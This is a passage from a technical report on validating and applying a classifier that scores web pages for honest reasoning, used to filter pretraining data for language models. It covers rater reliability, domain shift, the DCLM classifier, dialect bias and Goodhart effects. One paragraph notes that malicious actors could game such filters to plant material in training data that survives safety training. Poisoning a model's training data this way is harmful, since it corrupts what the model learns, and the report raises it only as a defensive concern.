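The classifier's weighted average F1 score was 0.74, compared with 0.47 for random guessing, and its kappa with the students' final labels was 0.49. It labelled about 40 per cent of both humble and arrogant comments as neutral, partly because the researchers had prompted it to choose neutral when in doubt. It almost never confused humility with arrogance. When the researchers used language models to assign the individual labels instead, the weighted F1 score never exceeded 0.52. This method is therefore better at recognising humility in general than at scoring separate habits.

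Even the score of 0.74 may be slightly too high, because D'Alonzo and colleagues compared prompts and models on the same small set of comments. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises tuning a model on different texts from the ones used to check it. The students also saw the original post and a second comment, while the classifier saw only the comment it was labelling. Some errors involved comments that quoted someone else's insults, and web pages that quote an opponent before replying could cause the same mistake.

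A later experiment with 355 participants gives the classifier some outside support. People who had rated themselves as more intellectually humble beforehand tended to write comments with higher scores. But when GPT-4.1 suggested humbler versions of participants' comments, the comments' scores rose by about 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1, while participants' ratings of their own humility didn't change. The same model produced both the suggestions and the scores, using nearly the same definitions, so the rise may reflect wording more than reasoning.

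### Experts on argument quality

Agreement can be lower still when experts judge whole arguments. In *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (Ng, Lauscher and colleagues, 2020), four experts with advanced degrees in linguistics scored arguments for cogency (whether the reasons are believable, relevant and sufficient), effectiveness (whether the argument persuades) and reasonableness (whether it helps resolve the issue and answers counterarguments). The table gives the experts' alpha in pilot studies.

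| Source | Cogency | Effectiveness | Reasonableness | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer forum | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Debate forums | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Restaurant reviews | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.34 |

Irony was one cause of disagreement. Three experts gave an apparently sarcastic defence of censorship 1, 5 and 2 out of 5 for effectiveness. Experts also disagreed about how to score arguments on trivial subjects, such as Batman versus Superman, because some gave lower scores when they considered the topic less worthy.

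A simpler annotation task may improve agreement with experts. Ng and colleagues cut an earlier scheme from 15 scores to four and turned the finer points into guiding questions. Paid crowd workers using the simpler scheme reached an alpha of 0.48 with existing expert ratings of reasonableness, compared with 0.13 in the earlier study.

Not all of these scores would work as a standard for honest reasoning. Effectiveness includes emotional appeal, and one of the questions about reasonableness is whether the target audience would accept the argument. That question would bring conformity bias into the expert scores themselves.

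Averaging scores from more raters makes them more reliable. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) tested a rubric that US intelligence agencies use to assess analytical reports. Its criteria come close to honest reasoning, since they include describing the quality of sources, explaining uncertainty and considering alternatives. Fifteen people with experience marking essays scored 64 reports after two hours of training. Reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.37 for one rater, 0.61 for the average of three and 0.90 for the average of all fifteen. Dropping one poorly suited criterion, on the use of visual information, raised reliability for three raters to 0.76, almost as much as doubling the number of raters.

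### Correcting for unreliable experts

Errors in the experts' scores make a classifier look worse than it is. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between texts rather than errors. If real differences and errors each have a variance of 1, the scores have a variance of 2 and a reliability of 0.50.

Errors that are unrelated to the classifier's score don't change its covariance with the expert scores, but they make the standard deviation of those scores √2 times as large. The correlation shrinks by the same factor:

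observed correlation = correlation with an error-free expert score × √reliability

With a reliability of 0.50, an observed correlation of 0.35 therefore implies a correlation of 0.35 ÷ √0.50, or about 0.49, with an error-free expert score. The next table shows the correlation the engineer would observe for the same classifier with different numbers of readers, if a single reader's reliability is 0.25.

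| Readers per text | Reliability of their average | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.43 |

*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) compares a model's scores with people's ratings of how safe streets look. Correcting for the ratings' reliability of about 0.53 raised the correlation from 0.26 to about 0.36.

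The engineer should correct only for the experts' errors. A filter would use the classifier's scores, errors included, so correcting for those errors too would overstate how well the filter works.

The correction assumes that the experts' errors are unrelated to the classifier's score. This assumption fails if both the experts and the classifier give higher scores to longer texts. If most experts share that preference, it also raises their measured reliability, because it makes their scores agree. The figure of 0.49 is therefore the classifier's correlation with the average opinion of many similar experts, which may differ from how honest the reasoning is.

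Reliability also depends on the texts. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated a judge with a constant error rate of 4.72 per cent. One common reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the texts differed in quality. An engineer therefore shouldn't use a reliability figure from one collection of texts to correct a correlation from another.

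The corrected figure can also be very uncertain. With 300 texts, an observed correlation of 0.35 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.25 to 0.45. After correction, the interval is 0.35 to 0.63, even if the reliability is known exactly. When reliability is very low, the correction is only a rough guide. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) estimates a reliability of 0.093 for one set of workers' ratings. That would limit even a perfect model to a correlation of about 0.30, although, according to the paper, this limit depends on the assumptions.

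### Length, fluency, topic and political side

A correlation with expert scores doesn't show what the classifier responds to. Suppose its score correlates at 0.35 with the experts' scores and at 0.5 with length, and the experts' scores also correlate at 0.5 with length. The correlation that remains after accounting for length is

(0.35 − 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5²) = 0.13

Most of the apparent success came from length. The same calculation works for fluency, using a separate rating of how well each text reads.

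Holding length constant can be too strict a test, because good reasoning takes space. Zhu built short science answers from correct statements and similar-looking wrong ones, partly to keep superficial clues weak, but the number of sentences still correlated at 0.63 with the number of correct points. Some drop in a classifier's correlation with expert annotations therefore doesn't necessarily mean it has failed, but if the correlation nearly disappears, the classifier has learned little besides length.

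Differences between topics can also produce a fairly high correlation. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested a language model that scored four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the top-scored answer for each prompt achieved just 21 per cent of the improvement that perfect choices would have made over random ones. A virtue classifier could rank science pages above political ones and still fail to identify the better of two political pages, so the engineer should calculate the correlation within each topic as well as across all of them.

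To check whether political side affects the classifier's scores, the engineer can compare its scores for left-wing and right-wing texts that experts rated equally. The classifier of D'Alonzo and colleagues gave r/socialism an average of 0.11, r/democrats −0.14 and r/Republican −0.17. These averages could reflect real differences in how people argue in each forum, or errors caused by one forum's vocabulary. Expert labels for texts from each forum would help to separate the two, as long as the experts come from more than one political side.

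### Controlled rewrites

Statistical controls can miss confounders that nobody has measured. A more direct test is to change one thing in a text and see whether the score moves.

The careful forecast about the town bridge contains the sentence "A late steel delivery could still upset that." Replacing it with "The new railings look much better as well" keeps the length and tone but removes a reason the forecast could be wrong, so a virtue classifier's score should fall. For a style-only rewrite, the engineer could put the whole post in lower case or make its sentences more formal while keeping every claim and qualification, and the score should stay about the same. Expert readers should score the original and each rewrite without knowing they are paired, to confirm that each rewrite changed only what was intended.

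Language models can produce thousands of such pairs, but they often alter grammar or tone without being asked. *RATE* (2024) describes a way to reduce this problem, developed for reward models, which score chatbot answers. The language model rewrites each text to change one attribute, then rewrites the result to change it back. Comparing the two rewrites, rather than the first rewrite and the original, should cancel out much of the effect of the unintended changes.

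Suppose a careful post scores 0.60. A rewrite that removes its qualification scores 0.62, and a second rewrite that restores it scores 0.75. Comparing the first rewrite with the original suggests that removing the qualification does no harm. But the two rewrites are similarly polished, and comparing them shows that the qualification adds 0.13 to the score. This method works only to the extent that both rewrites contain the same accidental changes.

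### The top of the ranking

A classifier can separate terrible pages from decent ones but fail to rank the decent ones. The combined marker score for forecast rationales had roughly this weakness. A developer who plans to keep or repeat only the highest-scoring pages needs to know how well the classifier distinguishes among them.

The classifier's correlation with expert annotation will be lower within the top tenth of the ranking, even if the classifier works equally well throughout, because the texts there have similar scores. If scores are normally distributed, an overall correlation of 0.35 falls to about 0.15 in that tenth. Distinguishing 0.15 from zero takes about 180 texts from the top tenth, but a study of 300 texts spread evenly over the ranking would include only about 30.

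The engineer can also compare the experts' average scores for the top 1 per cent of pages and the top 10 per cent as a whole. If the overall relationship between classifier and expert scores holds among these pages, the top 1 per cent should average about a third of a standard deviation higher. If the averages are the same, a stricter threshold would reduce the amount of text without improving its reasoning.

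### Experts and outcomes

Expert readers have biases of their own. Forecasters who rated rationales for usefulness strongly favoured long ones, which were no more accurate. Experts may also be less critical of a familiar conclusion, or mistake an unfamiliar one for bad reasoning. Choosing readers who agree with each other improves reliability but doesn't solve this, because it may select people with the same tastes. For example, *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024) compares language models with three experts from an earlier project. The researchers on that project had picked the three from a pool of seven because they agreed with each other in a pilot study.

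A codebook can add further problems. Some raters in Marcoci and colleagues' study complained that the rubric rewarded box-ticking, such as adding headings. One noted that a report could get a "fair" mark for stating a probability with no explanation, but lose marks for explaining it wrongly. Marcoci and colleagues left open whether high-scoring reports reach correct conclusions more often.

Forecast outcomes provide a check that doesn't depend on readers' tastes. An engineer could test whether each item in the experts' codebook predicts forecast accuracy, as Karvetski and colleagues did with their markers of reasoning. If forecasts with rationales that experts praise for "thoroughness" are no more accurate than others over many questions, that item should count for less.

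Outcomes can't replace expert annotation. Judging writers by whether their predictions come true favours confident language on easy questions, and most arguments about ethics or history have no outcome to check. An expert can also recognise that a writer has misrepresented an opponent, even if the writer's prediction comes true. The two standards have mostly different faults, so doing well on both makes a classifier more credible than doing well on either alone.

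### Language models as annotators

Language models can apply a codebook to far more texts than experts can, but agreement between models is a poor test of their accuracy. In *Rolling With Resistance*, two automatic judges had a kappa of 0.73 on one of the scales, while three trained human coders averaged 0.13. The judges may have read more consistently, or they may have made the same mistakes. Asking one model repeatedly doesn't help much either. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports strong correlations between repeated judgements of the same item in every setting it examines.

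Comparison with humans can also make a model look better than it is. If two readers disagree about a text, even a random label may match one of them. *Beyond correlation* (2024) reports that noisy human labels can hide a model's weakness. On items where people agreed almost perfectly, they agreed with each other much more than the models agreed with them. The engineer should therefore report results separately for clear and disputed texts. Testing only on texts where the coders agreed, as in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, leaves out the hardest cases.

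A random sample of human scores can correct a model's average leniency. Suppose a model gives 1,000 pages an average score of 3.4 out of 5. On a random sample of 50 of those pages, the model's scores average 3.5 and expert readers' scores average 2.9. Subtracting the difference of 0.6 from 3.4 gives a corrected average of 2.8 for all 1,000 pages. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends making this kind of correction even when the model seems to agree well with people.

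The correction fixes the average score but leaves the ranking of the pages unchanged, so a model that consistently prefers polished text will still rank it too high. It also assumes that the human scores are correct. With yes-or-no labels, an engineer who knows the readers' error rates can adjust for them, but *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that this requires the model's errors to be independent of the readers' errors among pages with the same true label. If both mistake a confident tone for good evidence, the adjusted figures will still be too favourable to the model.

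## Applying a forum-trained classifier to general web text

A virtue classifier can agree well with expert readers about forum comments and still do badly on the web pages a developer wants to filter. The usual cause is domain shift, a difference between the texts a classifier learned from and the texts it later scores. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), for example, describes three classifiers that engineers building an Arabic language model trained to separate good text from bad. On pages from a raw web crawl, one performed poorly and another only moderately well.

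### What changes between a forum and the web

| | Forum posts | Web pages | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genre | Replies to a question or opinion | News, shops, manuals, essays, fiction | Low scores for anything that isn't a reply |
| Length | Often a few sentences | Often hundreds of words | One careful passage hardly affects the score |
| Register | Informal, often in the first person | Often impersonal or promotional | "I think" counts for more than evidence |
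| Topic | The forum's subject | Anything | Subject words stand in for reasoning |
| Hedges | Usually express the writer's doubt | May protect a company from complaints | Disclaimers look like humility |
| Share of good text | Fairly high on a well-run forum | Probably low | Most of the pages kept are mistakes |

Text extracted from about 900,000 crawled pages in *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) averaged 3,227 characters per page, or roughly 500 English words. The median rationale in the IARPA forecasting tournament had 35 words. A 12-word admission of doubt makes up a third of such a rationale but only about 2 per cent of the average page, so a classifier that averages over all the words may barely respond to the admission on a web page.

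Scoring a page in passages and keeping the highest score makes a careless page more likely to pass. If the page has 20 passages, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing by mistake, the page has a 64 per cent chance of passing.

The meaning of a hedge also depends on the kind of text it appears in. A forecaster who writes "this may slip to July" is telling readers how sure she is, but "results may vary" on a shop's website mostly protects the seller. A careful news report may contain no first-person doubt because the reporter attributes the uncertainty to named sources.

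### Learning to recognise forum answers

The choice of negative examples can make these problems much worse. Suppose an engineer uses upvoted forum answers as positives and random web pages as negatives. The style of a forum reply appears in 95 per cent of the positives and 5 per cent of the negatives, while 70 per cent of the positives and 20 per cent of the negatives are careful. Style and care are unrelated within each set.

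An ideal classifier compares how common a text's features are in the two sets. Forum style is 19 times as common among the positives (95 ÷ 5), while careful reasoning is only 3.5 times as common (70 ÷ 20). The classifier multiplies the ratios for a text's style and care to get an overall ratio, *r*, and scores the text *r* ÷ (1 + *r*).

| Text | Style ratio | Care ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
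| Careful forum reply | 19 | 3.5 | 0.99 |
| Careless forum reply | 19 | 0.375 | 0.88 |
| Careful article | 0.053 | 3.5 | 0.16 |
| Careless article | 0.053 | 0.375 | 0.02 |

The classifier scores the careless reply much higher than the careful article. An ordinary test wouldn't reveal this fault, because the classifier would distinguish new positive and negative examples with 95 per cent accuracy.

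### The DCLM classifier

The best-documented classifier of this kind is the one for DCLM, the corpus whose method Olmo 3 later followed. The classifier's developers designed it to detect general quality rather than epistemic virtue, and they judged quality by the benchmark results of the models they trained. Its successes and failures are therefore evidence only about the method of applying a forum-trained classifier to web text.

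Li and colleagues trained it on 400,000 documents:

- *Synthetic instructions:* 100,000 positives from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic dataset of instructions and responses.
- *Forum answers:* the other 100,000 positives, from the Reddit forum r/ExplainLikeImFive (ELI5). Each consists of a post and its top-scoring answer. The post needed a score of at least 0, the answer a score of at least 5, and the thread at least three comments. If answers tied, the longest won.
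- *Web pages:* 200,000 negatives, drawn at random from a crawl that had already passed simple rules against spam.

Votes therefore affect only which positives are chosen. The training data contains no ELI5 answers that readers ignored or disliked, so the classifier can't learn what separates popular answers from unpopular ones. Each forum example also includes the question, so the classifier can use the question-and-answer format to identify positives.

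The developers suspected that the classifier might rely on repeated menus and copyright notices, so they extracted the text of the negatives with a program that removes most of them.

They then compared several sets of positive examples by training language models with 7 billion parameters on the filtered pages. In the table, "Core" is the average score on 22 tests, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100. MMLU is a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, where guessing scores 25.

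| Positive examples | Pages kept | Core | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 |
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4 |

A model trained with the same settings but without the classifier's filtering scored 38.3 on Core. The last three filters in the table seem to have been worse than no filtering on that measure. OpenWebText2, whose pages were selected by votes on Reddit links, scored lowest. The developers couldn't repeat most runs, so small differences in scores may be due to chance.

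These results don't show that ELI5's votes helped. The comparison doesn't separate ELI5 from OpenHermes or include a set of randomly chosen ELI5 answers, so the benefit could come entirely from the question-and-answer format, which resembles many of the tests. *Quality Classifier Comparison*, a short online report on similar experiments, concludes that adding ELI5 examples helped more than adding OpenHermes ones, and that positive examples from Stack Exchange gave the best predictions of text. But it gives no figures with these conclusions and doesn't test the votes either.

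In experiments with smaller models, training on unfiltered data gave a Core score of 27.5, and filtering with the classifier raised it to 30.2. Filtering with a language model that judged each page gave 28.6, though that model had 7 billion parameters and is now old.

Li and colleagues also tried PageRank, which scores sites by the links they receive and so acts as a kind of community signal for the whole web. They divided the pages into five groups by this score, and every group did worse than a mixture of all five.

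### What a high score selects

Developers often assume that a filter of this kind finds pages similar to its positive examples. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with five sets of positive examples, one of which combined OpenHermes and ELI5. Instead of DCLM's classifier, they used a logistic regression on numerical summaries of each document's content.

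Models trained on fewer, higher-scoring pages generally did better on a science test. But as filtering became stricter, the models got better and then worse at predicting the positive examples, for every set of positives except the science questions themselves. For two of the sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the positives worse than a model trained on unfiltered data.

The classifier ranks pages by how common their kind is among the positives relative to the web as a whole. Suppose one kind of page makes up 1 per cent of the positives and 1 per cent of the web, a ratio of 1. Another kind makes up only 0.1 per cent of the positives but 0.001 per cent of the web, a ratio of 100. The second kind ranks far higher, although the first is ten times as common among the positives. A page can therefore get a high score largely because it is unlike the rest of the web.

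Filtering web text with a classifier can be useful when much of the text is noise. In one experiment, Nait Saada and colleagues used a classifier to choose the top 20 per cent of pages, and a model trained on those pages scored 50.1 per cent. They also used the pages as positives for a second classifier. A model trained on the top 1 per cent chosen by that classifier scored 53.8 per cent. They conclude that such filtering helps mainly by removing bad pages.

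One study tested whether training on "better" text helps a model predict "worse" text. It mostly helped when the researchers made text worse by shuffling its words, but not when they defined quality by the classifier's score. They suggest that the score is closer to a measure of style or subject. Better benchmark results therefore wouldn't show that a filter for honest reasoning had found such reasoning, or even pages like its positive examples.

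Extreme scores point to a similar problem. In *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a new fastText classifier on the same kinds of positive and negative examples as DCLM's. The pages it gave a 0 per cent chance of being high quality included many well-formed texts that resembled news articles, such as a list of companies' donations during the pandemic. Many pages with a score of 100 per cent were nonsense.

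Seo and colleagues suggest that news articles scored badly because the web sample has many of them and the positive examples have almost none. The nonsense may have scored well because it contained symbols like those in OpenHermes's code and mathematics. Seo and colleagues were promoting a rival filter, and they give examples without counts, so how often these errors occur is unknown. Still, the examples match the invented table above, where an article gets a low score for its format however careful it is.

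### When good pages are rare

Even if a classifier made errors at the same rates on the web as on a forum, its precision, the share of kept texts that are honestly reasoned, would be lower on the web if honest reasoning were rarer there. Suppose it keeps 80 per cent of honestly reasoned texts (its recall) and 5 per cent of the others (its false-positive rate). The table shows its precision in collections of 10,000 texts.

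| Virtuous texts in the collection | Virtuous texts kept | Other texts kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,400 | 350 | 87% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 2% | 160 | 490 | 25% |

The 2 per cent figure is illustrative; the true share depends on the subject and on how strictly a codebook defines each habit. At that rate, three quarters of the kept pages would be false positives. The filter would still raise the share of virtuous pages twelvefold, which may be worthwhile, but it would be inaccurate to call the result a collection of honest reasoning. To restore a precision of 87 per cent, the engineer would have to cut the false-positive rate from 5 per cent to about 0.24 per cent.

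Keeping a fixed share of pages limits precision when virtuous pages are rarer than that share. If a developer keeps the top 10 per cent, as in DCLM, and only 2 per cent of all pages are virtuous, then at most 20 per cent of the kept pages can be virtuous, even with a perfect ranking.

The classifier's stated probabilities also need correcting. If half of its training texts were positive, a score of 90 per cent means odds of 9 to 1. On a web where 2 per cent of pages are virtuous, the engineer multiplies those odds by 2 ÷ 98:

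9 × 2 ÷ 98 = 0.18, which is a probability of about 16 per cent

This adjustment leaves the ranking of pages unchanged. It assumes that virtuous texts and other texts each look the same on the general web as on the forum, which is doubtful because the genres differ. If disclaimers and marketing copy doubled the false-positive rate to 10 per cent, precision would fall from 25 to 14 per cent.

### Whose writing gets a low score

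Some errors affect some groups of writers more than others. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) examines a widely used quality filter and argues that all methods of selecting "high-quality" text adopt a language ideology, a set of beliefs about whose language is good. It presents evidence that filtering large web sources makes training data more uniform, and says that language models behave in ways consistent with filters favouring text by "a narrow, powerful sector of society".

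A classifier trained on forum posts could underrate honest reasoning by writers from other backgrounds, even if its designers cared only about reasoning. It learns from positive examples of how the forum's users cite evidence or admit doubt, and other writers may do so in different words.

Suppose that 9,000 pages are in standard English and 1,000 are in a dialect, and that a tenth of the pages in each group are carefully reasoned. If the classifier recognises 80 per cent of the careful standard pages but only 50 per cent of the careful dialect pages, it keeps 720 careful standard pages and 50 careful dialect pages. Dialect pages make up 10 per cent of all the careful pages but only 6.5 per cent of the careful pages it keeps.

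An engineer can test the classifier for dialect bias by having people who write in both a dialect and the standard language express the same argument in each. The two versions should get about the same score. A language model could produce more pairs, but it might exaggerate the dialect or simplify the argument.

Replacing the classifier with a statistical filter doesn't necessarily help minority writing. The filter that Seo and colleagues propose discards documents whose mix of common and rare words is unusual for the corpus. They added Chinese text to an English corpus and set the filter to mark 10 per cent of all documents. The filter marked nearly all the Chinese text when it was 1 per cent of the size of the English corpus, but only about a tenth once it exceeded 20 per cent. The researchers consider this an advantage, because a model can't learn Chinese from a few pages. But the filter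 might also discard writing in a rare English dialect, which a model that knows English could learn from.

### Testing on unfamiliar communities

Leave-one-community-out testing, which holds each community out of the training data in turn, is an easy first check for domain shift. Some results are encouraging. Models trained on seven groups of topics from r/ChangeMyView lost little accuracy on the other 13, and the markers of good forecasting carried over to a later study. But each of these tests used only one kind of writing.

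Leaving out a whole platform is a harder test. An engineer could train on Stack Exchange, forecast rationales and Wikipedia edits, then test on r/ChangeMyView. Because the platforms have different signals, the engineer would need expert scores as a common standard. The engineer should report the worst result as well as the average. For example, correlations with expert scores of 0.40, 0.38 and 0.05 on three omitted platforms average 0.28, which hides the classifier's failure on the third.

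Another test is to score answers that readers of the training forum ignored or voted down. If these score almost as high on average as the forum's best answers, while ordinary web pages score far lower, the classifier has probably learned the forum's format. For the DCLM classifier, this would only require scoring the ELI5 answers that the selection rule left out.

### Better negatives and matched styles

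The most direct remedy is to take the negatives from the same forum as the positives. In the earlier example, suppose 95 per cent of the new negatives are also in forum style, but only 30 per cent are careful. Forum style is now equally common in both classes, so its ratio is 1 and it no longer affects the score. A careful article scores 0.70 and a careless forum reply 0.30, provided the classifier can recognise careful reasoning in an article.

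Li and colleagues varied the positives but kept random web pages as the negatives, so their experiments don't test this remedy. The engineer should expect lower training accuracy, because it is harder to tell apart two replies from the same forum than to tell a reply from a shop page. In this example, even an ideal classifier's accuracy would drop from 95 to 70 per cent, only because it could no longer use a misleading clue.

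A classifier trained only on forum text may give erratic scores to spam and product lists, which it has never seen. Running an ordinary quality filter first would remove many of these pages, but it might also remove careful news articles. A few simple rules against spam might therefore be a safer first step.

Style-matched pairs also address this problem. A language model could rewrite forum answers as short articles, keeping the claims, evidence and doubts, and the engineer would give both versions the same label. The model must rewrite both careful and careless answers, since otherwise the classifier could learn to treat the model's style as a sign of careful reasoning. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz raised educational-value scores by rewriting text in the style of Wikipedia, which shows how easily a change of presentation can affect a classifier.

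### A small labelled sample of web pages

The engineer can't measure the classifier's error rates on the web from forum data alone, so they also need expert labels for some web pages. Estimating precision takes fairly few labels. If 25 per cent of the kept pages are virtuous, labelling a random 200 of the kept pages gives an estimate accurate to within about 6 percentage points.

Recall is much harder to measure. In the example with 2 per cent virtuous pages, the classifier discards 9,350 of 10,000 pages, and only 40 of those are virtuous. A random sample of 500 discarded pages would contain about two virtuous ones. The engineer can improve the estimate by labelling more pages just below the threshold and weighting the results, but that could miss whole genres that score very low, such as the news articles that Seo and colleagues found. The sample should include some low-scoring pages from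 every major genre.

The engineer can also use these labels to correct the classifier. Adding a few hundred careful articles to the positives and careless ones to the negatives would give it examples in which care and format are no longer correlated. The engineer needs to keep these training pages separate from the pages used to measure errors.

### Setting thresholds by genre

A single threshold doesn't account for differences in normal writing between genres. Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *GneissWeb* with a readability score based on sentence length and the number of short words. Pages about science, education, technology and medicine were often harder to read, so a common threshold would have removed many good ones.

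They set more lenient thresholds for these four categories and report better benchmark results than with a filter that ignored category. Results got worse when they also relaxed the rule for news and politics, business, and personal finance, so an engineer needs to test each genre separately.

These thresholds applied to readability and the number of tokens per character. Emami Gohari and colleagues also used the DCLM classifier, but with the same threshold in every category. They reduced their dependence on it by accepting pages that passed either it or a second classifier, trained mostly on synthetic textbooks, stories and blog posts.

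Keeping the top 10 per cent of each genre would be a crude version of this approach for a virtue classifier. It would prevent forum-style pages from crowding out news, but it assumes that careful reasoning is equally common in every genre. If only 1 per cent of celebrity news pages were careful, at least nine tenths of those kept would be careless. A developer could avoid that assumption by using the labelled web sample to estimate how often a given score is correct in each genre. With 20 genres and 100 labels in each, this would take 2,000 expert readings.

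### Pages the classifier shouldn't score

A score for honest reasoning means little on some pages. A character in a novel may be arrogant and wrong because the plot requires it, a bus timetable lists times without hedging, and most computer code doesn't argue for anything. The classifier should abstain on such pages and leave them to other filters, because treating the missing score as a zero would remove whole genres from the corpus.

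Results on code give some idea of what is lost when a filter is used outside its main subject. In *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on web pages chosen by the DCLM classifier and on pages chosen for their variety. The table gives average accuracy on seven language tests and the number of bits needed to encode each byte of code, where lower is better.

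| Web pages used for training | Language tests | Bits per byte of code |
|---|---|---|
| Top 40% by the DCLM classifier | 50.2% | 2.67 |
| 40% chosen for variety | 48.9% | 2.56 |
| Random | 47.7% | 2.73 |

Ma and colleagues attribute the difference on code to the classifier removing too many code-related pages. The difference was much smaller, but still present, when code from another source made up 30 per cent of the training data. The DCLM classifier's selection still beat random pages on code, so the filter was not harmful for code, though it was less suitable than the alternative.

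Recognising genres takes little enough compute to do across a large corpus. Emami Gohari and colleagues trained a fastText classifier for each of their four categories on 800,000 documents, with labels from an existing commercial program. Similar classifiers could identify fiction, code and reference pages. Pages that mix genres need more care. For example, a programming tutorial may contain 50 lines of code and a thoughtful explanation of when the method fails, so the virtue classifier should skip the code and score the explanation.

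## What happens when the score is used to select training data

A virtue score that works fairly well on ordinary web pages can work much worse on the pages that a strict filter keeps. The filter keeps only the highest-scoring pages, and a page can score high because it is unusually careful or because it has a lot of something else the classifier rewards. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes worse once people use it to select or reward something.

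### Four Goodhart effects

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of intelligent agents, follows Manheim and Garrabrant in listing four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. All four can affect a virtue score.

Regressional Goodhart arises because the score reflects other things besides virtue, so filtering on it selects for those too. The paper's example is choosing basketball players by height alone. Some pages at the top of a virtue ranking will be there only because their wording resembles that of careful forum posts.

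Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches texts so unusual that the score no longer tracks honest reasoning. Forum posts with two or three hedges may well be more careful than posts with none. But some web pages hedge even settled facts, such as the boiling point of water, and a classifier that has learned to score hedging highly may rank these pages at the top.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises a score by changing a feature that accompanies honest reasoning but doesn't produce it. For example, careful writers often cite sources because they have checked their claims. If a developer has a language model add citations to existing pages, the scores will rise, but nobody will have checked the claims.

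In adversarial Goodhart, someone exploits the score for their own ends. A supplement seller who knows about the filter could add "Some experts disagree" to a one-sided page, and that might be enough to pass. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that malicious actors could exploit quality classifiers this way to get their material into training data. They cite research in which the effects of planted text persisted after safety training.

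### The arithmetic of a stricter cut

If scores are normally distributed, keeping the top 10 per cent of pages raises the average score by 1.755 standard deviations, and keeping the top 1 per cent raises it by 2.665. The average of any trait linearly related to the score rises by the same number of standard deviations multiplied by the trait's correlation with the score. The table assumes a correlation of 0.3 for virtue and 0.7 for polish.

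| Pages kept | Rise in score | Rise in virtue | Rise in polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| All but the lowest 20% | 0.350 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Top 50% | 0.798 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Top 10% | 1.755 | 0.53 | 1.23 |
| Top 1% | 2.665 | 0.80 | 1.87 |

Tightening the cutoff from the top 10 per cent to the top 1 per cent discards nine tenths of the remaining text. It raises virtue by another 0.27 standard deviations and polish by another 0.64.

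Average virtue still rises with each stricter cut, so this is the mild form of the problem. The developer gets less than the scores suggest, because pages that score 2.665 standard deviations above average are only 0.80 above average in virtue. *Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat, since Bayesian statistics can correct for it. Here, multiplying each score by 0.3 gives the page's expected virtue. This corrects the estimates but leaves the ranking unchanged.

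The effect of selecting by score depends on how the score's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure that equals the goal plus an error. Normally distributed errors produce only a weak Goodhart effect. But if the errors follow a power law, which makes extreme values much more common, and have a thicker tail than the goal, then among the top scores the goal tends to decrease as the score increases.

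A small group of bad pages can have a similar effect. Suppose that 0.5 per cent of the pages are lists of decorative citations that outrank everything else, and that their virtue is one standard deviation below the average of the ordinary pages. These lists make up 5 per cent of the top 10 per cent of pages, where average virtue is still 0.46. If a stricter filter keeps only the top 1 per cent, half of the selected pages are lists and average virtue falls to −0.07, slightly below that of the unfiltered text.

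Averages can hide this kind of weakness. When Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz rewrote documents in the style of Wikipedia, FineWeb-Edu's average score rose the least of the three classifiers they tested. But with a pass mark of 4 out of 5, it wrongly accepted about 1 per cent of the rewritten documents. The researchers judged it the least effective of the three at keeping false positives out of the highest scores.

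### Strict filtering in practice

Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, varied the strictness of a filter. The filter was a fastText classifier trained to distinguish ordinary crawled pages from pages that Reddit users had linked to. Gao used six settings, which discarded between 41 and 93 per cent of the documents. He drew on more raw text for the stricter settings so that every training set was 40 gigabytes, then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each.

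Average accuracy on 13 tasks rose at first and then fell as the filter became stricter. Some tasks showed no clear trend, but on almost all tasks the most heavily filtered model wasn't the best. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 discarded about 98.7 per cent of documents, more than any of Gao's settings.

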